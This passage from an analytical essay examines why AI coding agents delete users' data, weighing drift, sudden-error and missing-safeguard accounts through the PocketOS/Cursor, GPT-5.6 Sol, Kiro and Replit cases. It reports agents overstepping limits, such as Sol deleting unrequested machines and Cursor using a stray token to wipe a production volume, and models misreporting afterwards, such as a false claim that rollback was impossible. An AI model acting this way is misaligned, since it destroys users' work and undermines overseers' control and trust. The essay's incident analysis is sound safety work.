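The same card describes a second kind of error, in which the agent does what it set out to do but goes beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI found that Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, and attributed it to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. In one internal case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their processes and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be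 lost.

OpenAI wrote that the absolute rate of such behaviour remained low but advised users to supervise the agent, particularly over long tasks. Less than a week after the date on the card, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reported three developers' complaints of lost data alongside these findings. OpenAI had therefore measured a raised risk before the users encountered it, as one would expect if the failures came from the model's ordinary behaviour.

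Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a different test, set in workplace applications such as email and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but each task had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI then repeated the test with its default confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, neither model took a destructive action. A model can still disobey an instruction, but the policy evidently lowered Sol's error rate in this test.

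The rule of three applies to these zeros as well. If a zero came from 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. OpenAI similarly cautions in the Astra card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The card's largest test comes closer to everyday coding. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models generate the next one. Another model simulated the responses from files and services. An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged Sol 73 times, or about once in 740 tasks, and Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600.

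Someone who gave Sol 20 such tasks a day at that rate would have about a 78% chance of getting through nine days without a serious flag, and about a 20% chance of getting through sixty. For Astra, the chances would be 89% and 47%. These figures overstate the risk of losing data, because the flags also cover things like evading security controls. OpenAI also warns that the results don't directly measure how the models behave outside the company. But at rates in this range, many users would go a long time without a serious flag, and a good number of them would eventually get one.

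Anthropic reports similar behaviour but gives no comparable figure. In its assessment of Mythos 5, it wrote that the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. None of these results describes the latest systems, since Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI has already released GPT-6.2 versions of both Astra and Sol.

One of OpenAI's findings complicates the sudden-error account. Sol overreached more when its instructions stressed persistence, and OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was partly to blame. The error rate therefore depends on what people ask for. A user who is pleased with an agent may start giving it longer and harder jobs and telling it to keep going until they are done. The user's trust has then raised the risk, as the drift account would predict, even though the user has removed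 no safeguard.

### Why nothing stopped the error

A supporter of the drift account can accept the arithmetic but object that it explains only the trigger and not, in Rasmussen's terms, why the other defences had gone. However, p in the formula already includes those defences, because it combines how often the agent errs with the catch probability, which is the chance that a safeguard or a person stops the harmful action in time. If people check less, p rises even though the agent is no worse.

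The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone's checking had weakened. In both cases above, a careful person might well have let the harmful step through on the first day. Gupta's agent issued commands that looked right, and the other developer's agent wrote a script with a plausible guard. Adversa describes a case from October 2025 in which the developer Mike Wolak still had Claude Code's permission system switched on. The system didn't detect that a command would expand to delete everything the agent could reach. Wolak approved the command and lost all his own files on that machine.

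According to Adversa, agents make the same slips as competent engineers, but under worse conditions. A person types one command, watches the result and notices within about a second if something is wrong, while an agent runs dozens of commands a minute and may not check any of them. On this view, the user's oversight was too slow from the start, so a mistake could get through even if that oversight never declined.

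Adversa also argues that a more accurate model might make matters worse, because users become less cautious when failures are rare. The arithmetic partly supports this. Cutting p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the share of users with sixty clean days from 30% to 89%, so many more users would have a record that seems to justify less caution. The formula cannot show whether they would act on it. If they did, a sudden error and drift would both have contributed to the eventual loss.

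The objection is strongest when the data cannot be recovered. Bad luck can explain a wrong command at any time, but with an independent backup, losing the 48,218 files would have been a nuisance lasting a few hours. Nothing in the developer's admission about GitHub suggests that they had once kept proper remote copies and later stopped, so as far as the record shows, they never had an independent backup.

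## The case that the safeguards were never there

According to the missing-safeguard account, the typical failure is like the loss of the 48,218 files, which apparently never had an independent backup. Two theories of industrial accidents explain how a system can run for years with such a gap and then fail, even though no one has become less careful.

### Latent conditions and normal accidents

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished the active failures that set off an accident from the latent conditions that let it happen. An active failure is a mistake by someone operating the system, with almost immediate effects. A latent condition comes from an earlier decision by a designer, manager or rule-writer, and may cause no trouble until an active failure coincides with it. Reason compared latent conditions to germs that live in a body without making it ill.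 He later compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up.

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, which was an active failure. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the ship had made many safe crossings without ever having a warning light to show their position.

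A latent condition is a state of the system, and drift is one way the system can get into that state. In Reason's theory, a hole in the safeguards may have been there from the start, or it may have opened as staff slowly abandoned a precaution. Finding a hole after an accident therefore doesn't show whether the safeguard was lost through drift or never existed.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some systems will have accidents even if everybody follows the rules. These systems are interactively complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from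 how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

Drift theorists think a group would have been safer if it had kept to its original standard. Perrow doubts that this is enough. He also warns that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that may interact unexpectedly. He thinks it is better to simplify the system or slow it down, so that people have time to recover from a mistake.

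### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account of the PocketOS deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also give 24 April. Some reports date the deletion to the Saturday instead. For example, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls the Sunday "the day after the initial incident".

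The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its newer backups, without asking for confirmation.

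When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Like Gemini CLI's message to Gupta, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The reply also quoted a rule against destructive commands, which Crane counts as a safeguard that failed. But the rule, as the agent quoted it, covered only "git commands", which manage versions of code. It did not cover a request to delete a disk at a hosting company, so it would have been a poor defence even if the agent had followed it exactly.

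On Saturday morning, people arrived at car rental firms to collect vehicles, but the firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Why Crane called it systemic

Crane blamed the loss on how two suppliers had designed their products, rather than on "one bad agent or one bad API". Most of his complaints concern Railway. Its API deleted production data on a single request, its tokens carried far more permissions than their purpose required, and its backups were on the same disk as the data they were supposed to protect.

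Fixing any one of these weaknesses could have limited the harm. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been limited to managing domains. Crane could have cancelled the deletion if there had been a delay, and he could have restored Friday's data himself if he had had separate backups. All of these weaknesses existed before the agent started its task. In Reason's terms, the agent's guess was the active failure and Railway's design created the latent conditions.

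PocketOS also had some reason to feel safe. Railway's documentation describes daily backups kept for six days, weekly backups for 27 and monthly backups for 89. But Crane found a line elsewhere in the documentation stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He later told ABC News, according to Leib, "I thought we were protected."

Railway conceded much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

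However, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token could do everything. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. He admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to excessive access.

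A narrower token might not have saved the database. The ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in which part of an account they reach, and he mentions none that can manage domains but cannot delete volumes. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, where the deleted volume was. So Crane may have been right that Railway offered no token suited to the job, even if he was wrong that the tokens had no limits. After the incident, a customer replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* still wished for "scoped API keys". Another customer thought the danger was leaving a powerful key in "a random file", which PocketOS itself had done.

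Crane says the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive actions did not work. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

### The backup that Crane did not know about

Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data from what Abdelwahab calls disaster backups, which Railway keeps at another site for every customer in case of events such as a fire or hardware failure.

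An independent backup did exist, so the missing-safeguard account is wrong on this point. PocketOS lacked a backup that it knew about and could restore by itself. The deletion caused about two days of disruption, but the hidden backup prevented permanent data loss. Many retellings stop at Crane's first post and so overstate the damage.

A delay on deleting volumes would not stop an agent from erasing tables inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had erased tables this way asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. A reply explained that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event.

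Perrow's theory fits the speed of the accident well. One request led straight to the loss of the database, and Railway's 48-hour delay is the sort of slack he recommends. His idea of unforeseeable interactions fits less well, because Railway's documentation already described the permanent deletion and what would happen to the backups, and the company fixed the problem within days. These were ordinary holes of the kind Reason describes, which somebody could have found and closed beforehand.

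### What came before the deletion

Crane does not say how long PocketOS had been using Cursor, or whether the agent had worked well until then. He mentions that some customers had been with PocketOS for five years, but that does not show how long the company had used the agent. The case therefore cannot count as a failure after long trouble-free use.

The token had access to the whole account when the agent used it, and neither Crane nor Railway mentions any change in its permissions after PocketOS created it. Neither says when PocketOS created it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls it only "long-lived".

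There had been earlier warnings, mostly to the suppliers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer tried to fix a database that would not start because it had two volumes in the same place. According to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applies only to deletions made in the dashboard.

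That customer's post does not mention an agent. It is the best evidence in this case for the missing-safeguard account, because the same gap let a similar slip destroy a production volume, with no sign that anybody had come to trust an AI too much. It also shows that Railway's staff knew about the gap and, at least in that exchange, treated it as documented behaviour. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported a similar loss with a different cause, apparently in the weeks before Crane's. This customer had asked Railway's own agent to look into a connection error, and the agent deleted the database and its disk.

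Crane also lists earlier failures by Cursor, including the one in December 2025 when it ignored an instruction not to run anything. He does not say whether he knew of them before 24 April. If he learned of them while writing his post, he cannot have become used to them before that date.

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

PocketOS is a small company, but in February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage involving an AI agent at a large one with established procedures, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to delete an environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

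Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, which GeekWire identifies as *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. In it, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one region. No customer contacted Amazon about it. An engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job) with "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's statement as quoted by The Stack.

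The two sides disagree about whom to blame, but they agree that a safeguard was missing. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, but it calls this a coincidence and attributes the problem to the engineer's overly broad access. It defends Kiro by saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which is also what the missing-safeguard account claims.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's Q Developer tool had been involved in a second incident, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". So the December outage is the only one that both sides confirm.

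The Decoder also reports that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for these changes, although AWS would normally require it. Amazon's rebuttal does not address this. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

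If AWS required approval for people's changes but had never extended that rule to changes made through Kiro, the safeguard was missing on the route the agent took. Railway's case looks similar. The company had built an undo period into the dashboard that people used, but not into the API that programs used. Crane described the general problem to ABC News: "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

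Amazon's retail business had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of a note in which the executive Dave Treadwell wrote that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person acted on the agent's advice, the case provides little evidence about an agent's permissions. But Amazon again said that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

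None of these sources covers how long the AWS engineers had used Kiro or how well it had worked for them. The Kiro outage supports the view that large organisations can also leave gaps in their safeguards, but it is no better than the PocketOS case as evidence about what happens after a long period of trouble-free use.

### Could the excessive permission be old drift?

A drift theorist can reasonably reply that someone had to grant the excessive permissions, and that an access rule that looks like a design flaw in April may be a loosened version of a stricter rule from January. Anyone who saw only the last of Dekker's maintenance schedules would have thought the airline had always worked that way.

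The reply is plausible, but it could defend the drift account against any evidence, since one can always imagine an earlier, stricter time. Like any claim of drift, it needs a dated record of a stricter practice that people relaxed because things had gone well. PocketOS fell short of what a security expert would recommend, but that doesn't establish drift, because a company that never restricted its tokens had no stricter practice to relax.

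The useful record for the token would be Railway's log of when PocketOS created it and what access it had. If PocketOS had earlier used a token limited to one project and replaced it after months of smooth work, that would support the drift explanation. Crane's account suggests instead that somebody created the token for a small job without realising how powerful it was. Abdelwahab's "path of least resistance" resembles Rasmussen's pressure towards less effort, but that pressure can exist without a history of success.

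Two other parts of Crane's story leave more room for drift. He does not say whether Cursor showed an approval prompt before it sent the request. A person who saw a command to delete a volume during a staging task might have stopped it, so if PocketOS had turned prompts off, it would matter a great deal when and why. The other part is the three-month-old backup, which survived the deletion. A single copy from January would tell us little, but the dates of any older copies would show whether PocketOS had made backups regularly until then and let the safeguard lapse.

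Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API has "always" carried out an authenticated request directly, so the company did not remove an earlier delay. It added an undo period to the dashboard and left the API as it was. Railway had designed the API for engineers and their scripts, but agents now use it too, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that they stretch the assumptions behind it. A safeguard can become inadequate in this way without anyone weakening it, because more callers encounter the same gap, and they work faster and understand less about what they are deleting.

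The evidence from AWS is mixed. "Broader permissions than expected" implies that somebody had intended narrower ones, and the missing second approval was, according to the Financial Times, a departure from normal practice. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that leadership wanted 80 percent of its target group to use the tool every week, the kind of pressure from above that Rasmussen described. But a usage target can put agents into more jobs without relaxing any rules. To establish drift, Amazon's records would have to show that someone had widened the engineer's role after it was set up, or that second approvals had become rarer over earlier Kiro changes. If the role was too broad from the start and no one had ever required a second approval for Kiro's changes, there were no safeguards for the engineers to relax.

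## How the three explanations can be told apart

The three explanations disagree about what, if anything, had changed by the time an agent did its damage. A short formula helps to locate the disagreement:

expected daily loss = n × p × (1 − c) × L

Exposure, n, is the number of actions a day that could do harm if they went wrong, and p is the chance that any one of them is destructive. The catch probability is c, so 1 − c is the chance that a destructive action gets through. L is the average loss when one does, in money or hours of work. In the earlier calculation for clean runs, p also included people's failure to catch mistakes. Here c covers that separately, because the drift explanation is mainly about people and their safeguards.

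In the drift explanation, past success lowers c (for instance, a user stops reading commands) or raises L (for instance, a team lets its backups lapse). In the sudden-error explanation, all four numbers stay the same and the user is unlucky. In the missing-safeguard explanation, c was close to zero from the start.

### A 32-fold rise in risk

Suppose a hypothetical agent takes 50 risky actions a day at first, and its developer catches nine out of ten destructive ones. Two months later, the agent is no better or worse, but it takes 200 risky actions a day and the developer catches only two out of ten destructive ones.

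| | n | p | 1 − c | Destructive actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | One in 2,000 days |
| Two months later | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | One in about 62 days |

The daily risk has risen 32-fold. Greater exposure accounts for a factor of four and weaker checking for a factor of eight, since misses rose from one in ten to eight in ten. Only the factor of eight is drift in the strict sense, because heavier use does not relax any safeguard. The developer would probably not notice either change, because even at the higher risk, the chance of no loss in the next thirty days is about 62%.

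If each loss costs $10,000, the expected loss goes from $5 a day to $160. But if the developer also has an independent backup that cuts the cost of a deletion to $500, the expected loss is only $8 a day, even with the weaker checking and heavier use. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS deletions with the one at Grigorev's company, DataTalks.Club. In all three, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data.

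The formula also implies that drift raises risk proportionally more for users who started out checking carefully. When c falls from 0.99 to 0.9, ten times as many destructive actions get through, whereas a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 lets through only about 14% more.

A new model can change p overnight without any change in people's habits. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests and ran current models on them. When they later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of these tests, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models tested earlier. In five of the tests, it avoided a mistake that at least four of those models had made. An update may also raise p. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5. Investigators should therefore check whether a failure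 closely followed a model change before they blame the user.

### Five questions for every case

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator can ask five questions about any case. The table gives the answers expected if a single explanation fully accounted for the case, with the two forms of drift in separate columns.

| Question | Drift: relaxed controls | Drift: accepted warnings | Sudden error | Missing safeguard |
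|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the relevant control exist at first? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Did someone relax it on a known date? | Yes | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Was past success the reason? | Yes | Yes, because earlier warnings had led to no disaster | No | No |
| Would the control have stopped the act? | Yes | Not necessarily | No, or it missed by chance | Yes |
| Had the user come to accept warnings? | Not necessarily | Yes | No | No |

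The right explanation may differ from one safeguard to another, and asking about all of them together would hide the difference. For example, a company might have switched off its approval prompts after a month without problems and never have had an independent backup. The loss of the prompts would fit the drift account, and the lack of a backup would fit the missing-safeguard account.

"Unknown" has to remain a possible answer to questions such as whether PocketOS had a narrower token before the powerful one. A lack of records is not evidence either way.

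Mike Wolak's loss in October 2025 is easier to classify. Claude Code's permission system was on and nobody had relaxed it, but it did not stop the command that caused the loss. That fits a sudden error, unless Wolak had previously read such commands more carefully. Adversa does not report whether he had.

The hardest question is usually whether a control would have stopped the act, because it concerns something that did not happen. An investigator can sometimes test this. If the user had stopped using a restricted token, the investigator can send the same deletion request with a restricted token to a copy of the system. Human oversight can't be tested this way, because nobody can go back to the first week and show the user the deletion command to see whether they would have stopped it.

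### Why a loosened setting is weak evidence

Suppose an investigator finds that a user switched off approval prompts three weeks before the agent deleted the data. How strongly this suggests drift depends on how many other users switch off prompts without losing data.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Say that the investigator starts with even odds that drift caused the failure. If it did, there is a 0.8 chance that the records show a loosened control. (The chance is below 1 because records are incomplete.) If something else caused the failure, there is still a 0.3 chance, because some users loosen controls without coming to any harm from it. The probability of drift, given the loosened control, is then:

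(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The discovery raises the investigator's estimate that drift was the cause from 50% to about 73%, which still leaves more than a one in four chance that it was not. If most users loosen their controls, the 0.3 might instead be 0.7, and the estimate would rise only to 53%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the incidents described here.

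More specific evidence is stronger because fewer unaffected users would share it. Many people switch off some prompt, but far fewer would have removed the one restriction that protected the lost database and written at the time that the agent no longer needed it. If only 5% of other users had a record like that, and drift would still produce one 80% of the time, a 50% probability of drift would rise to about 94%.

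To find the base rate, an investigator needs data on users who lost nothing. For example, 8 of 10 users who lost data might have relaxed a control. If 8,000 of 10,000 users who lost nothing had also relaxed one, relaxing it made no visible difference. If only 3,000 had, users who relaxed a control lost data about nine times as often as the rest.

Even the ninefold difference could mislead, because users who trust an agent may also give it more work. If the users with relaxed controls ran four times as many actions, their failure rate per action would be only a little more than twice as high.

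A high failure rate among people who check little would not prove drift. Suppose half of all users catch nine destructive actions in ten, the other half catch two in ten, and none of them ever changes. The second group would suffer 89% of the losses. Someone who read only about the losses would mostly see weak oversight and might assume it had once been stronger. Distinguishing drift from a habit that was always poor requires following the same users over time.

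Little data of this kind is public. Anthropic's figure that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode indicates that loose settings are common, but it doesn't distinguish people who became less careful from people who used loose settings from the start.

### Removing the suspected cause

Research on failures in the agents themselves faces the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished record what caused a failure and what merely occurred alongside it. They cite a study by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures in 150 records into 14 types and noted that failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. An investigator who found such a failure in an unsuccessful run could easily have blamed it for the outcome.

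Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose saving the state of the computer partway through a session, changing only the suspected part of the agent's history, and letting the agent continue from there. To test whether context compaction led to a deletion, a researcher could run one copy of the agent with the full conversation and another with the summary. Both copies must start from the same saved state, and the researcher must measure whether a restored copy behaves like the original. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's trial, copies that looked identical agreed with one another every time but often diverged from the live run, because the saved state had left out part of a random-number generator.

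Researchers can't rerun a user's history to test for drift, but they can test the rival claim that an ordinary hazard was enough to cause the harm. Wang and colleagues built most of their 108 tests in two versions, with and without the hazard that the original report blamed. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

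In their version of the Replit case, the agent had to fix a broken search function during a code freeze, and the software tests used the production database. Running the tests was a normal way to check the repair, but it wiped the production records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions. A shared database can therefore lead to this kind of loss without any change in anyone's habits, which favours the missing-safeguard account.

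The experiment is limited evidence about the real event. Wang and colleagues could not see Replit's logs and filled gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions. None of the five models reproduced the harm in 51 of the 108 tests. Older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 of those 51, so p has probably fallen for some of these mistakes since the original incidents.

The tests also contain no real user whose attention could fade. In some versions the agent had to get confirmation from a simulated user, who approved only actions that the task called for, and none of the five models caused harm in those versions. This helps judge whether a control would have stopped an act, but the simulated user never gets bored or starts to trust the agent. A real user might approve a request to run tests without realising what they would delete.

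### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Anyone who investigates a deletion already knows how it ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was false for most of them.

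Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Being told an outcome also changed how the students weighed the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students told no outcome. Similarly, an investigator may see a changed permission setting as the turning point after a deletion, even though the same change might have looked like a sensible way to save time after an uneventful month.

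Asking people to disregard the outcome did little to reduce the effect. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess how other people without that knowledge had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. A commentator who thinks that a user "should have seen it coming" is in the same position as these students, and knowing the outcome makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were.

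The size of the effect is less certain than these results imply. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two more recent ones failed. Hindsight bias is still a reason to be cautious about judgements made after a loss, but not to dismiss them all. An investigator could reduce the bias by cutting off the record of a failed session just before the deletion, mixing it with records of uneventful sessions, and asking reviewers which users were taking unreasonable risks.

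### Which cases become public, and what the catalogues record

The public cases are an unusual selection. A deleted company database makes news, while a command that a backup rendered harmless does not. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of agent failures and security weaknesses, and warn that controls that hold are seldom reported. Their counts depend on who chooses to publish, so they give no failure rates. (Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

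Selection may also favour stories that resemble drift, so public cases may exaggerate how often failure follows long trouble-free use. This is a guess, based on the idea that people are more likely to post about, and journalists to cover, a trusted agent that becomes destructive after months of good work than one that fails in the first hour. A user who loses a few files on the first day may just uninstall the program.

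No incident catalogue is close to complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on two large public collections, the AI Incident Database (1,505 records) and AIAAIC (2,249 records). The first had 16 records with "agent" in the title and the second had 20, but only six of these incidents appeared in both.

The catalogues also leave out most of what the five questions require. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, on the Replit deletion, has a summary, a date, the parties involved, five press reports and labels assigned by software, including "Lack of capability or robustness". It has no field for the permissions the user had granted, when those permissions changed, or how long the agent had worked without trouble. The *Agent Incident Registry* has fields for more detail about each agent and its safeguards, but the sources often don't supply it. For 390 of the 487 records,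 the sources contain no information on whether a control worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The scores depend partly on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This helps in judging whether a control would have worked, but the scoring does not cover earlier permissions or the length of trouble-free use. METR's definition also leaves out honest mistakes such as Gemini CLI's failed folder command. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's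 own tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so the list offers little evidence about ordinary customers' use of agents over several months.

Some entries contain errors that matter for L. The OECD runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. According to its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the Replit deletion caused "permanent data loss", but Lemkin got the data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent deleted "all backups", but Railway still had one at another site. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed sources available, they corrected 76, usually for a number, a date or a model's name. Another two contradicted their sources. The headline of one said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television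 show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Missing logs and interested witnesses

Better records of the failure would settle some disputes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and companies using agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers what it would take to prove that an agent acted without consent. To prove this in Summer Yue's case, the program running OpenClaw would have had to record her consent as structured data, separate from the conversation, and the agent would have had to delete the emails through a dedicated tool. If the agent had used a general shell command, the record could show that nobody approved the command, but not which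 emails it deleted.

Such a log would cover the day of the deletion. Showing drift also requires the log from the first week, with the date of every change in permissions. A settings file that shows only the current rules doesn't give these dates, so a rule added on the first day may look exactly like one added the day before the loss.

Without logs, investigators depend on accounts from the people involved, who have something at stake. Fortune's report on the Replit deletion relies on Lemkin's posts and on what the agent wrote when he questioned it. A user who has lost data has a reason to stress how well the agent had worked before, since this makes their trust in it look reasonable. A supplier has a reason to stress what the user did, as Amazon did when it blamed misconfigured access controls. Either may be right, but admissions against a witness's own interest deserve more weight, such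 as the one about GitHub by the developer who lost 48,218 files, or Railway's about its process for creating tokens.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Many of these stories include a message in which the agent seems to confess. Headlines in the AI Incident Database's Replit entry quote the agent as having made "a catastrophic error in judgment". Such messages are less typical than the coverage suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving files. Among the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%.

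The model generates a confession after the event, from the conversation so far. The harness keeps no record of the model's reasons for the model to look up later. If the user has just accused the agent of destroying a company's data, an apology that accepts the blame is a likely continuation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes this point about the Replit case in *Do not yell at the language model*. He infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the agent until it admitted fault, and notes that Lemkin also asked it to write an apology to Replit's support team.

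A model asked a different question may defend a mistake just as fluently. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked language models to explain actions that were demonstrably wrong. Two of the models each justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and a third did so in 19 of 20. They quoted the relevant figures correctly but attributed the error to a sensible-sounding motive, such as saving costs. The samples were small, and two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

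In a confession, an agent often says what would have prevented the error, such as checking whether a disk was shared. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested a related ability by asking models what change to the facts would have changed their decision. The answers tended to be either trivially true or misleading, and the models did not try to predict their own behaviour unless prompted. An agent's account of what would have prevented its error is therefore poor evidence of whether a safeguard or a clearer instruction would have stopped it.

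An agent's confession can still be a useful lead. The agent usually has its recent commands in the session record, unless context compaction has removed them, so its description of what it ran may well be accurate. An investigator can compare that description with the logs and the state of the files. For example, Lemkin could directly test the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, and the claim was false.

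## The Replit database deletion, day by day

Jason Lemkin posted about Replit almost every day in July 2025, so his case is one of the best-dated incidents. He was "vibe coding", describing the software he wanted in ordinary language and having the agent write it. His posts show what he thought of the agent before and after the deletion. They are an incomplete record because, as The Stack points out, he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

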